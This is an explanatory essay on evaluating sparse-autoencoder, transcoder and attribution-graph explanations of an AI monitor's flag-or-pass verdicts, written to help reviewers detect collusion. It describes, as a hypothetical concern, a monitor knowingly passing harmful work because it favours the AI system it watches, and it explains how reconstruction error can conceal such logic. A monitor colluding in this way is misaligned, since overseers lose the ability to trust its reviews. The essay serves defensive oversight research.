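# Judging a partial mechanistic explanation of an AI monitor's flagging decisions

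## What the monitor decides and what a dictionary method shows of it

In AI safety, a monitor is a language model that reads another AI system's outputs or actions and decides whether to flag them for review. Developers use monitors because AI systems now produce far more text and code than people can check. But a monitor is itself a large neural network, and nobody can read the reasons for its decisions directly from its weights. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover such reasons from the numbers inside a network. Their explanations are partial, meaning that they account for only some of the computation behind a decision. A reviewer who receives one as evidence that a monitor is trustworthy therefore has to judge what it leaves out as well as what it covers.

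### Flag, pass and the verdict score

Several kinds of tool are called monitors. *Train on prefill, monitor at decode* (Mallagundla and Patel, 2026) describes two. Guard models, such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma, are separate language models, often with billions of parameters, that classify prompts or responses. Probes are small classifiers that read the internal state of the model generating the text. Of the two, only the guard model fits the definition above, and it is too complex to inspect directly, unlike a linear probe.

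The monitor's verdict is either "flag", which sends the item for review, or "pass", which lets it through. Like any language model, the monitor writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each token it computes a number, called a logit, for every token it could write next. The verdict score is the logit for "flag" minus the logit for "pass" just before the monitor writes its verdict. A positive score means flag. If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of flagging at a score of *s* is 1/(1 + e^−*s*), which is 50% at a score of 0 and about 88% at a score of 2.

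In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) took a similar reading from LLM judges, which are language models that grade text. They recorded the logits for the tokens "1" to "5" at the first position after the prompt, converted them to probabilities and rounded the expected value to get the judge's rating. A score distinguishes a narrow pass from a confident one, and an explanation can then describe what raised or lowered it. If a monitor writes out its reasoning before the verdict, that reasoning is part of the input used to compute the score, and much of the decision may be made while the monitor is writing it.

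### Collusion and the items that pass

A monitor colludes when it knowingly passes harmful work because it favours the system it watches. One workable, testable meaning of "knowingly" is that the monitor's internal state carries the information that the work is harmful. Favouritism is the cause if the monitor would have flagged the same work from another source. A monitor that overlooks a subtle security hole in a program is making a mistake, and one that is lenient with everyone is badly calibrated, so neither is colluding.

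It is hard to tell favouritism from error using a monitor's verdicts alone. The best evidence comes from research on self-preference, the tendency of LLM judges to rate their own outputs too highly. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reproduces four prominent experiments while controlling for the judge's uncertainty. Uncertainty accounted for an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and half of the reported values lost statistical significance, though some bias remained. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) finds that the bias differs clearly depending on whether the judge identifies an output as its own. Self-preference is milder than collusion, since it need not involve harm. But if favouritism can depend on recognition, a test set without genuine work from the monitored system could miss it entirely.

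A monitor colludes by passing harmful work, so a reviewer checking for collusion needs an explanation of why the monitor passes such work. Monitoring teams collect, read and discuss flagged items, but an explanation built only from them may describe the monitor's reasons for flagging accurately and in full and still contain nothing that bears on collusion. On flagged items, any collusive logic was either inactive or too weak to change the outcome. Harmful items that the monitor passed are hard to find in ordinary records because the monitor has already marked them as fine. Someone has to find them by inspecting passed items by hand, or write harmful items on purpose.

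### Activations as sums of features

As the monitor reads an item, each layer adds its output to a list of numbers kept for each token. This list is called the residual stream, and its values at a given layer and token are the activations there. Haldar and colleagues studied the 27-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3, in which the list has 5,376 entries. A single entry rarely has a single meaning. The usual explanation, called superposition, is that a model has to represent more properties than the list has entries, so it stores them as overlapping directions, and one entry helps represent many unrelated concepts.

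Dictionary methods try to undo the overlap. The most common one, the sparse autoencoder, has two halves. An encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of feature activations, nearly all of them zero. A decoder multiplies each feature activation by that feature's learned direction and adds up the results. Training brings the sum as close as possible to the original activation while it keeps the number of active features small. For any one activation, the outcome is

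activation = sum of (feature activation × feature direction) + bias + reconstruction error

The bias is a constant that the dictionary adds to every reconstruction. The reconstruction error is the original activation minus the other terms on the right-hand side, so the equation holds exactly for every dictionary, even a useless one, and is no evidence of quality. The size of the error matters, and analysts usually report it as the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU), which is the mean squared error divided by the total variance of the activations.

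A transcoder applies the same idea to a step of computation. It takes the input to one of the model's feed-forward blocks, which process each token separately, and predicts the block's output, again as a sparse sum of features. The left-hand side of the equation is then the block's output. A sparse autoencoder describes the network's state at one place, whereas a transcoder also approximates how the block turned its input into its output.

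Neither method supplies meanings for its features. A feature begins as a numbered direction, and a person or another language model has to read the text that activates it and propose a description, which may be wrong. Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith (2026), in *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis*, had one model describe each of 32 features from its five strongest examples and a second model apply the description to 100 new examples. Eighteen of the 32 descriptions passed the statistical test. A dictionary can also be built from the data of a different model than the one it is supposed to explain. In this study, the features came from embeddings, which are numerical summaries that a separate model made of the responses being compared. The features describe the kind of text the judges preferred and contain no information about how the judges arrived at a preference.

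### What the explanation leaves out

The remainder is all that a dictionary-based explanation fails to account for. It has three parts:

- Reconstruction error. No feature represents this part of the activation, but the later layers of the monitor receive it along with the rest, so it can still move the verdict. Methods that draw the computation as a graph enter it as an error node.
- Features without a reliable label. These are inside the dictionary, and the analyst can measure them, but nobody knows what they stand for. Haldar and colleagues looked up public descriptions of the Gemma 3 features that tracked summary quality. The descriptions were about numbers and code.
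- Computation that the method does not trace. A dictionary for one layer gives no account of how earlier layers produced the activation or what later layers did with it. Token positions matter too. Haldar and colleagues recorded only the last token of the prompt, and so excluded any feature that fired while the judge was reading the article.

Shrinking one unexplained part of a model's decision may not shrink the others. Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, built a reward model, a network that scores candidate responses while developers train a chatbot on human preferences. Their model computes the score only from a weighted sum of dictionary features, so reconstruction error cannot affect it. But many features still lack a description, and the layers that feed the dictionary are as opaque as before.

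*IR³* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) likewise splits a reward into contributions from separate features, which it can do because the last layer of its network is linear. That network is a reconstruction of the reward, trained to account for how preference training changed a chatbot's behaviour, and its scores correlated with the true reward at 0.89 or better. Anyone who used such a reconstruction to explain a monitor would have to add the mismatch between it and the monitor to the remainder.

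### Why a claim of absence needs coverage

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In a safety case for the monitor, a partial explanation would support the claim that no collusive logic drives its verdicts. Showing that such logic is absent requires much more of the explanation than showing that it is present.

*Inside the Unfair Judge* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of a claim of presence. Xu and colleagues studied how irrelevant cues, such as a note that most reviewers found an answer unhelpful, shift the scores of LLM judges. In three open models, they located directions in the activations that correspond to such cues. Adding a direction to the activations at one layer made the judge score a clean input as if the cue were there, and subtracting it from a biased input restored the original score. Random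 directions of the same size moved scores about a tenth as much. These results establish that the judges contain directions that can be used to increase or reduce biased scoring, even if the rest of the network remains unexplained. Xu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the judge has no other route to a biased score.

Nobody can show in this way that something is absent from the network, since any unexamined part might contain it. Suppose the monitor passes a harmful item with a verdict score of −1.5. The labelled features, whose descriptions have been tested, contribute +0.5 in total, all for sensible reasons, and the remainder contributes −2. The monitor would have flagged the item on the labelled features alone, so the remainder determined the verdict. Even an accurate list of labelled features does not show whether the −2 reflects collusion, a gap in the monitor's skill or a harmless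 quirk.

Coverage is how much of a stated quantity the explanation accounts for. An explanation may account for 95% of the variance in the activations but much less of the verdict score, if the missing 5% lies along the direction that separates flag from pass. A coverage threshold therefore means little without a stated quantity. For collusion, the relevant items must be stated too, because high coverage on items the monitor flags does not guarantee high coverage on items it passes.

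### The nearest published analyses

Researchers have applied dictionary methods to reward models, text classifiers, LLM judges and at least one guard model, all of which turn text into a score or a label, as a monitor does. None of the four studies closest to the reviewer's task looked for collusion, so their results apply to collusion only by analogy.

In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained two reward models, with 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, on about 102,000 pairs of responses from safety datasets. They fitted a sparse autoencoder to decompose the activations three-quarters of the way through the network into 16,384 features, and ranked the features by how differently each fired on preferred and rejected responses. GPT-4o rated the top-ranked features for relevance to safety, and the researchers kept 32 that received the highest mark.

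To test the selection, they used these features to pick out the training pairs with the strongest safety signal, reversed the preference label on 5% of the data and trained again. The smaller model's safety score fell from 92.3 to 71.8, and its score on ordinary chat did not fall. Reversing 5% of labels at random left safety almost unchanged. The features clearly track something about safety in the training data, but there is little evidence that they produce the reward on a given response. Multiplying one feature by five did raise the score of the preferred response, by 1.04 on average across 20 safety pairs and by 0.02 across 20 chat pairs. The 32 features make up 0.2% of a dictionary for a single layer. The experiments do not measure how much of the reward comes from these features, the other features and the reconstruction error, so the 32 features could account for most of a score or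 very little of it.

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, did the same for a classifier that sorts news articles into four topics. Their dictionary has 6,144 features for one layer, with eight active on any token. Their tool, SAEfarer, ranks features by the outcomes of the articles that activate them, for instance by the share that the classifier labels as business when the true topic is science and technology. This ranking would transfer well to a monitor, where an analyst could look for collusion in the features most common among harmful items that the monitor did not flag.

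The answer would be only a lead to investigate, because the rankings reflect correlation, not causation, as Kerrigan and colleagues acknowledge. The rankings also ignore how strongly a feature fires, although a feature can respond to a broader topic when it fires weakly. For example, one feature responded strongly to nuclear weapons and weakly to international conflict in general. The paper gives no figure for reconstruction error, and one of the five doctoral students who tried the tool thought the quality of the dictionaries would limit it.

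Haldar and colleagues studied the task closest to a monitor's. They decomposed the activations of two LLM judges as they graded 1,600 news summaries on four criteria. A few dozen features per criterion tracked the ratings of human experts. In seven of eight comparisons, simple classifiers fitted to those features agreed with the experts better than the judge's own ratings did. The gap was widest for fluency, where Gemma 3's ratings scored −0.42 and the classifier scored 0.56 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). This may be partly because the instructions penalised formatting problems and all the summaries were in lower case.

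For a monitor, a gap of this kind would suggest that information about harm was available inside the model but did not affect the verdict. That partly supports the word "knowingly". Because this evidence is also correlational, it does not show why the information went unused, or even whether the model ever uses those features.

*NExT-Guard* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the only guard model among the four. It scores each dictionary feature by its average activation on unsafe text minus its average on safe text, scaled by the spread, and typically keeps the top 32. A weighted sum of those features detected harmful prompts with an average F1 score (a combined measure of precision and recall) of 90.8, against 84.4 for the guard model's own verdicts, so here too the activations held information that the verdicts did not use.

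However, the list would be a one-sided explanation of those verdicts. Feature activations are never negative, so each selected feature can only push the risk score up, and the ranking discards features that pull the model towards a pass. Fang and colleagues describe their dictionary in one passage as a public one for the base model, and in another as one they trained on the guard model itself. A reviewer of any such analysis should ask which model the dictionary was trained on, because training a base model into a monitor may create directions that the base model's dictionary lacks.

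## Checking how well the dictionary reconstructs the monitor's activations

A dictionary-based explanation describes a reconstruction of the monitor's activations, so its value depends on how faithful that reconstruction is. Analysts check this by measuring the distance between the reconstruction and the original activations, or by substituting the reconstruction into the monitor and seeing whether its behavior changes. They more often report the distance, which can look almost perfect even when the dictionary misses a large part of the information a monitor needs to decide whether to flag something.

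### What FVU measures

Let x be an activation, x̂ its reconstruction and x̄ the average activation. Over a large set of tokens,

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

where ‖ ‖² stands for the sum of the squared entries. An FVU of 0 means that the reconstruction is perfect. Replacing every activation with the average would give an FVU of 1, and a bad dictionary can do worse than that. Some papers call the same quantity normalised mean squared error, and many report variance explained, which is 1 minus FVU.

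The total variance in the denominator of this fraction comes mostly from the directions along which activations vary widely, whether or not the model's decisions depend on them. A dictionary that reconstructs those directions well can therefore have a low FVU even if it reconstructs everything else badly. In many language models, one direction contributes most of the variance. Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that 70% to 99.9% of the variance in middle layers lies along the first principal component (PC1), the single direction of greatest variance. Early layers are known to cause this by writing very large values into a few entries of the activations at a few tokens, often the first token of the text. These values attract attention from other tokens.

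### Error outside the dominant direction

Delisle and Tan trained sparse autoencoder dictionaries on ten models: GPT-2, four Pythia models, Qwen-2.5-7B, two Llama 3.1 models and two Gemma 2 models. They trained each dictionary on residual stream activations from a middle layer, using five million tokens of Wikipedia text. Each dictionary had four times as many features as the activations have dimensions, and at most 64 features could be active per token. For most models they trained five dictionaries that differed only in their random seed.

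Because PC1 is at right angles to all the remaining variance, which Delisle and Tan call content variance, FVU splits exactly into two terms:

FVU = w1 × (FVU along PC1) + (1 − w1) × (content FVU)

Here w1 is the share of the variance that lies along PC1. The dictionaries reconstructed PC1 almost perfectly, with less than 0.3% of the total error along it, so the first term nearly vanishes and

content FVU ≈ FVU × 1/(1 − w1)

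This approximation was accurate to within 0.2% in the nine models where they measured it.

Suppose an analyst reports that a dictionary explains 99% of the variance in a monitor's activations, and that PC1's share of that variance, w1, is 0.97. FVU is then 0.01. If all of the error lies outside PC1, content FVU is 0.01/0.03, or about 0.33, which means the reconstruction misses a third of the variance outside PC1. Any error along PC1 would lower content FVU, so a third is the upper bound.

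The most extreme case was Qwen-2.5-7B. Its dictionaries explained 99.96% of the variance but left 33% of the content variance unexplained, so the usual figure understated the error about 890 times. Delisle and Tan measured the following on held-out text:

| Model | Share of variance along PC1 | FVU | Content FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% |
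| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 96.2% | 0.86% | 22.7% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% |

Judged by FVU, the Qwen dictionaries are 180 times as accurate as those for Gemma-2-9B. Outside PC1 they are the worse of the two.

PC1 still matters for the model's predictions. When Delisle and Tan fixed it at its average value in Qwen-2.5-7B, prediction loss rose from 2.58 to 8.44. But PC1 holds little of the information a monitor would use to judge a text. Delisle and Tan also trained simple classifiers on the activations of eight models to recognise sentiment, emotion and news topics. Removing PC1 changed average accuracy, which was between 79% and 86%, by less than 0.2 percentage points. Classifiers given only PC1 scored 38% to 40%, not far above guessing. Content FVU is therefore more informative for a monitor.

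The size of the problem depends on how the developers prepared the activations. In Google's Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries, content FVU is typically about twice the total FVU. In the older Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries, the two are usually within about 5% of each other. However, OpenAI rescales each activation before encoding it, which hides the effect. For the same GPT-2 dictionary, content FVU is 1.03 times the total in the rescaled activations and 10.9 times the total in the original activations, which the model uses.

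Leaving out tokens with extreme activations has a similar effect. Qwen Scope, a set of dictionaries for Qwen models, was trained with extreme activations removed. At layer 7 of Qwen3-8B, two of these dictionaries have an FVU of 21% and 24% when the most extreme 0.8% of activations are excluded. On all activations, their FVU is above 100%, which is worse than always predicting the average. The monitor still computes with the excluded activations, though an analyst may have good reasons to leave them out. Excluding only the first token is not a reliable fix either. It lowers PC1's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stays at 99.7% in Qwen-2.5-7B.

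### Important features that do not recur

An explanation usually starts from the most important features, and a dominant PC1 can also distort the ranking of features by importance. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much setting each one to zero raised the model's prediction loss, then checked whether a dictionary trained from another random seed contained a counterpart, meaning a feature pointing in nearly the same direction (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). In GPT-2, Qwen-2.5-7B and three of the Pythia models, an average of 43.5 to 48 of the top 50 features had no counterpart. Of 50 features picked at random, only 19 to 27 would have lacked one. In the two Gemma models, where PC1 is weakest, 87% and 92% of the top features had a counterpart.

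A dictionary can rebuild PC1 with one feature that points along it, or with several that point partly along it and whose other components cancel out. The training objective limits only the number of active features, so it favours neither solution, and each run produces a different set. Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned features tiles. Each dictionary has 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of its active features. Setting one tile to zero breaks the cancellation and leaves a large error outside PC1, which harms the model's predictions. In four models, removing only the part of each top feature that lies outside PC1 caused 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. A tile can therefore rank high because of how the dictionary happens to divide up PC1, even if it represents nothing in the model. An analyst who lists a monitor's ten most important features could get ten different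 ones after retraining the dictionary, which also undermines any labels given to the first ten.

The correction is to subtract PC1 from the activations, train the dictionary on what remains, and add PC1 back to the reconstruction. In the affected models, this raised the share of top-50 features that recur from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. An analyst who cannot retrain the dictionary can instead remove from the ranking every feature that points noticeably along PC1. This removes less than 4% of the features, and 77.5–96% of the new top 50 recur. Dictionaries trained with a direct penalty on the size of feature activations, an older design, hardly need the correction, since 95–100% of their top features recur without it.

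The correction improves the reconstruction itself much less. Content FVU fell by a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, from 33% to 22%, but by only 0.8% to 4.9% of its value in the other eight models. Across all nine, between 11% and 28% of the content variance remained unexplained.

These dictionaries were small, and more training data would probably make their features more stable, though a shortage of data would not explain why the most important features in a dictionary recur less often than its ordinary ones. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) trained dictionaries for Gemma-2-2B on different amounts of text and compared them with one trained on 500 million tokens. Only 2% of features closely matched features in the 500-million-token dictionary after 5 million tokens of training, and 29% did after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close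 to its final quality at 5 million tokens, so a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately long before its features become stable.

### The splice test

The splice test measures how the reconstruction error affects the monitor's output through later layers, which FVU does not. The analyst runs the monitor up to the chosen layer, replaces the activations there with their reconstructions, runs the remaining layers as usual and compares the output with that of an ordinary run. Any difference is due to the reconstruction error because nothing else has changed.

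Most researchers measure the result by the rise in prediction loss (cross-entropy), which is low when the model gives a high probability to the actual next token. In nine of Delisle and Tan's models, splicing in the ordinary dictionaries raised the loss by 0.08 to 0.24. Their correction reduced this rise by 44% in Qwen-2.5-7B and by 0.6% to 10.6% in the other models.

Such numbers are hard to judge without a point of comparison, so many papers report the share of loss recovered. *Aligned Training* (2026), a study of how to make features more stable, uses the standard formula, which is equivalent to

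loss recovered = (H₀ − H*) ÷ (H₀ − H)

where H is the model's normal loss, H* is the loss after the splice and H₀ is the loss when the activations are all set to zero. The weakness is in H₀. Zeroing the residual stream wrecks the model, so nearly any reconstruction looks good beside it. If the loss is normally 2.5 and zeroing raises it to 12.5, a dictionary that raises it to 2.7 scores 98%.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) gave an example of this in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*. Their dictionary of 16 million features, trained on OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4, scored 98.2% on this measure. But when the dictionary's reconstruction replaced the original activations, GPT-4 predicted text only as well as a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. They proposed lost training compute as a more natural unit. The result is for a single early dictionary and is weak evidence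 about the quality of current ones, but the criticism of the zeroing baseline still applies because papers published in 2026 continue to use it. Converting loss into compute also requires knowing how loss falls with compute in similar models, which a team with a single monitor may not know.

### Counting verdicts that flip

For a monitor, the share of verdicts that flip after the splice (from flag to pass or from pass to flag) is a more useful measure than prediction loss. Prediction loss is averaged over all the tokens in a text, whereas the verdict score depends on two logits at one position. A spliced monitor could therefore predict text almost as well as before and still lose the small logit difference that separates flag from pass.

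*Mind the Tail* (2026) applies a similar test to an image model. It reports how much the splice shifts the predicted probabilities and how much it lowers a fixed classifier's accuracy. Accuracy alone would not be enough for a monitor, because if the splice made 30 correct verdicts wrong and 30 wrong verdicts correct, accuracy would stay the same even though 60 verdicts had flipped.

The flip rate also needs a baseline. Suppose a monitor flags 3% of the items it reads. A useless dictionary that made the monitor pass everything would flip only 3% of the verdicts, so a flip rate of 2% would be poor. The analyst should count flips separately for flagged and passed items. The analyst should also report how far the verdict scores moved, because a score far from zero can shift a lot without changing the verdict.

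Harmful items that the monitor passes but the spliced monitor flags deserve particular attention, because the monitor passed them only due to information that the dictionary failed to capture. The splice test cannot identify that information, and measuring how much each part contributed to the score requires attributing the individual verdict. Even if no verdict flips, the features themselves may still contain collusive logic.

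A result on a sample of items also leaves some uncertainty about the rest. In *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026) turn splice results into an upper bound that holds with a stated probability. They average the absolute change in loss across inputs, so that rises and falls cannot cancel, and add a margin that shrinks with the square root of the number of inputs. The inequality behind this margin also applies to flips, so if 10 of 1,000 held-out items flip, the true flip rate is below 4.9% with 95% confidence.

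The bound applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the sample. A thousand items of ordinary traffic may include none of the kind on which a monitor would collude. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal also use a threshold that is very low for this purpose, since they count their bound as informative if it beats a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability.

### Reconstruction error compared with random error

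An early result suggested that dictionaries made systematic errors in directions that mattered to the model. If reconstruction error were only random noise, the monitor's later layers might mostly ignore it. In March 2024, the researcher Wes Gurnee reported that replacing a GPT-2 activation with its reconstruction changed the next-token predictions more than replacing it with a random point at the same distance from the original, by a factor of about 2 to 4.5 depending on the layer.

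Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, reproduced the finding, then tested it against different baselines. Gurnee's random points were equally likely to lie in any direction, but real activations vary far more in some directions than in others. Lee and Heimersheim moved the activation along the difference between two activations from other texts, or between two artificial activations with the same statistics. Compared with these baselines, the dictionary's errors no longer looked unusually harmful. The errors and baselines had similar effects at layer 6, but how closely they matched varied considerably between layers. Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, write that the effect disappears with the better baseline, a slightly stronger claim than the layer-by-layer results support.

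The later finding means that the error disrupts predictions roughly as much as a shift of the same size in a realistic direction, which could still change a close verdict. An analyst who tests a monitor's robustness by adding noise equally in all directions will also tend to underestimate the effect of a reconstruction error of the same size.

### Lower explained variance with better behaviour

FVU and the splice test can rank two dictionaries in opposite orders. In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) used a linear formula to predict the large part of a later layer's activation that is carried forward from earlier layers. They subtracted this prediction, trained the later layer's dictionary on what remained, and added the prediction back when reconstructing the activation.

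Poduval and colleagues tested the method on four layers of Pythia-1.4B. Ordinary dictionaries explained 82% to 90% of the variance, depending on how many features could be active, while the new ones explained 78% to 86%. They then spliced the dictionaries' reconstructions into all four layers, at first giving each dictionary activations from an unmodified run. The new dictionaries led to a lower prediction loss than the ordinary ones at every setting. Their lowest loss was 2.40, compared with 2.26 for the unmodified model.

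The results were more mixed when each dictionary received activations that earlier splices had already altered, as happens when the model runs on reconstructions. Ordinary dictionaries did better with few active features, but the new ones did better with 160 or more. In Gemma-2-9B, the new dictionaries did better at every setting and roughly halved the increase in loss, from 1.59–2.37 to 0.74–1.09. On Pythia, ordinary dictionaries were usually better for removing a misleading cue from a classifier without harming its accuracy. Even so, a reviewer who chose between the two kinds by explained variance alone would often have picked the one that preserved less of the model's behaviour.

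The Gemma results also show how errors build up across layers. The new dictionaries raised the loss by 0.03 to 0.06 with clean inputs, but by 0.74 to 1.09 when each splice affected the next. In Pythia, the sum of the damage from single-layer splices was often far from the damage from the joint splice, so an analyst can't rely on adding up single-layer results. An explanation that follows a decision through several layers of a monitor therefore needs a splice test that replaces all those layers at once.

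### Figures a reviewer should ask for

A reviewer should ask for every figure to be measured on the monitor's own inputs, in their usual length and format. Delisle and Tan tested one public dictionary for Pythia-160M on the same kind of text in pieces of different lengths. FVU was 2.4% on 128-token pieces and 11.9% on 2,049-token pieces, although content FVU hardly changed (19.4% and 17.8%). The massive activations made up a smaller share of the variance in the longer pieces. A figure measured on short encyclopedia extracts therefore cannot replace one measured on long agent transcripts or code.

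The analyst should report FVU with the dominant direction (PC1) and without it (content FVU), along with w1 and a list of any tokens left out, so that the reviewer can check the arithmetic. If content FVU is far from FVU/(1 − w1), either the dictionary reconstructs PC1 badly or the analyst computed the figures on different tokens.

The reviewer should see the distribution of content FVU across items, the worst cases, and separate figures for harmful items that the monitor passed, because an average can be low even when error on a few items is high. For example, if content FVU is 20% on 9,980 items and 80% on the 20 harmful items that the monitor passed, the average over all items, weighted equally, is 20.1%. Training a larger dictionary may not fix the worst cases, because Engels and colleagues found that larger dictionaries mostly have high error on the same passages as smaller ones.

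All of this applies to every layer the explanation uses, since a good result at one layer does not guarantee a good result at another. In Llama-3-8B, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal found that reconstructions at later layers preserved the model's predictions much better than those at early and middle layers, while in GPT-2 the layer made little difference. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a large set of dictionaries for Qwen3 models and reports generally good reconstruction, but an unusually poor result for one attention block at layer 2.

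## Dividing a single verdict between features and error

The splice test can show that a verdict depends on the reconstruction error, but it does not divide the verdict score among the features and errors that produced it. Analysts make that division with an attribution graph, which maps the computation behind one output on one input and assigns a number to every connection. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic developed the version described here, and several of the newer studies below build on it.

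### Making the computation linear

An analyst can split a score into contributions that add up only if the computation is linear, so that each part has the same effect whatever the other parts do. A language model is not linear. The analyst gets around this by fixing several quantities at the values they took on the item under study. *DifFRACT* (2026) lists the necessary changes for an image generator, and they are essentially the same for a language model:

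- Feed-forward blocks. A transcoder's features take the place of each block. The analyst then adds back the reconstruction error for this item as a constant.
- Attention. Attention layers carry information from one token to another. One calculation sets how strongly each token draws on the earlier ones (the attention pattern), and another sets what it receives from them. The analyst freezes the pattern and leaves the rest as it is.
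- Normalisation. Before each block, the model divides the activations by a measure of their size. The analyst freezes the divisor.

Ameisen and colleagues call the result a local replacement model. Its output on this item matches the monitor's exactly, but only because the error constants supply whatever the transcoders miss.

The graph has a node for each input token, each active feature and each output. It also has an error node for every layer and token position, so a 36-layer monitor reading a 2,000-token item would have 72,000 error nodes. For a monitor, the natural output node is the verdict score, such as the difference between two logits. Each logit is a linear function of the final activations once the final normalization's divisor is frozen, so the difference is linear too.

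The edge from a source feature *s* to a target *t* has the weight

A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the source's activation and w(s→t) is the amount that one unit of activation adds to the target's input. This amount is a sum over every linear route between the two nodes, whether straight along the residual stream or through attention heads with their frozen patterns. The analyst computes all the edges into a target with one backward pass through the monitor. For an error node, the error vector itself replaces the feature's activation and direction. Apart from any constant terms, the edges into a feature add up to its input, and the edges into the verdict node add up to the verdict score.

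### A flag and a pass

Suppose an analyst has grouped the edges leading into the verdict node by source for each of two items. To keep the sums short, suppose also that the input tokens contribute nothing directly.

| Source | Flagged item | Passed item |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled features | +2.6 | +0.9 |
| Unlabelled features | +0.1 | −0.6 |
| Error nodes | −0.3 | −1.5 |
| Verdict score | +2.4 | −1.2 |

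The labelled features account for the flag, because they add up to more than the whole score and everything else would have had to total −2.6 to change the verdict. If their descriptions concern things like stolen credentials, the reviewer has a reasonable explanation of why the monitor flagged this item.

For the passed item, the remainder outweighed the labelled features and decided the verdict. Better labelling would not explain why the item passed, because the labelled and unlabelled features together still give +0.3, and the error alone took the score below zero. If the item was harmful, this is the pattern a reviewer should worry about most, since the labelled features favoured flagging it.

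Percentages are a poor way to report such results. The labelled features contributed 108% of the flagged item's score and −75% of the passed item's. Dividing by the sum of the absolute values gives more sensible figures, 87% and 30%, but hides the direction of each contribution, so a reviewer should see the signed numbers. Knowing which layers and tokens the error came from also helps. If most of the −1.5 error came from tokens naming the code's author, the analyst would know where to look next, even without knowing what the error represents.

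### Error that acts through labelled features

The table covers only the last step of the computation. A labelled feature gets its input from earlier nodes, and some of those may be error nodes.

Suppose the labelled features' +0.9 on the passed item consists of +1.9 from features for suspicious code and −1.0 from a feature labelled "routine maintenance". The analyst examines the edges into the maintenance feature and finds that error nodes supply 80% of its input. A proportional split therefore assigns −0.8 of its contribution to error. The labelled features now contribute +1.7 and the error −2.3, and the total is unchanged. The label may be accurate, but nobody knows why the monitor classed this harmful item as routine maintenance.

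A proportional split can also understate the error's effect. In Ameisen and colleagues' transcoders, a feature is active only when its input exceeds a threshold. If the remaining 20% of the input were below that threshold, removing the error would turn the feature off, so its whole −1.0 would depend on the error.

Error nodes have no incoming edges, so the graph cannot show whether an error in layer 20 came from well-understood features in layer 10. The explanation therefore stops at the −2.3 contributed by error nodes, though the cause may lie in earlier layers.

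### Adding up every path

An analyst who wants to trace error through all the intermediate features at once needs to add up a very large number of paths. Ameisen and colleagues do this by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. Let A be the matrix of these rescaled edges. An entry of A gives the influence of one node on another in a single step, an entry of A² gives the influence over all two-step paths, and so on. The total influence over paths of every length is

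B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The series ends, because influence in the graph only runs forward through the network.

*Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives exact definitions of two scores based on B. Every path back from the output ends at either an input token or an error node. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens and so travels only through features. The completeness score is a weighted average, over the output and all the features, of the share of each node's input that does not come directly from error nodes. Each feature is weighted by its influence on the output, and the output has a weight of 1.

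In a small example graph, the verdict node takes 60% of its input from one feature and 40% from an error node. The feature takes 75% of its input from the item's tokens and 25% from another error node. The replacement score is the tokens' influence on the verdict, 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45. The completeness score is higher, at (0.60 + 0.6 × 0.75)/(1 + 0.6), or about 0.66.

Completeness gives partial credit to a graph in which most nodes are mostly explained. Replacement counts only paths that contain no errors, so it falls as paths get longer. If errors supply a fifth of every node's input, completeness is 0.8 for any graph, but replacement is 0.8 for one-step paths, 0.51 for three steps and 0.33 for five.

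Neither score can replace the signed table. Both omit the direction of each contribution, so an error that reinforced the verdict counts the same as one that opposed it. An unlabelled feature also counts as explained in both scores. On the passed item, half of the verdict node's direct input counts as covered by features, although less than a third comes from labelled features.

### Scores for actual models

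Ameisen and colleagues used cross-layer transcoders, in which a feature reads the activations at one layer and can add to the feed-forward output of that layer and every later one. They trained these transcoders for a small 18-layer research model and for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The largest transcoder for the small model had 10 million features and an average reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features and an average error of about 21.7%.

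They also ran the small model with transcoders in place of all its feed-forward blocks, with no error constants and with attention free to change. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50% of test prompts. These prompts were moderately hard, because the researchers kept only those that the original model got right with less than 80% confidence. A monitor's choice between two words may be easier to preserve than a choice among thousands, but the 50% figure shows how much a local replacement model depends on its error constants to match the original perfectly.

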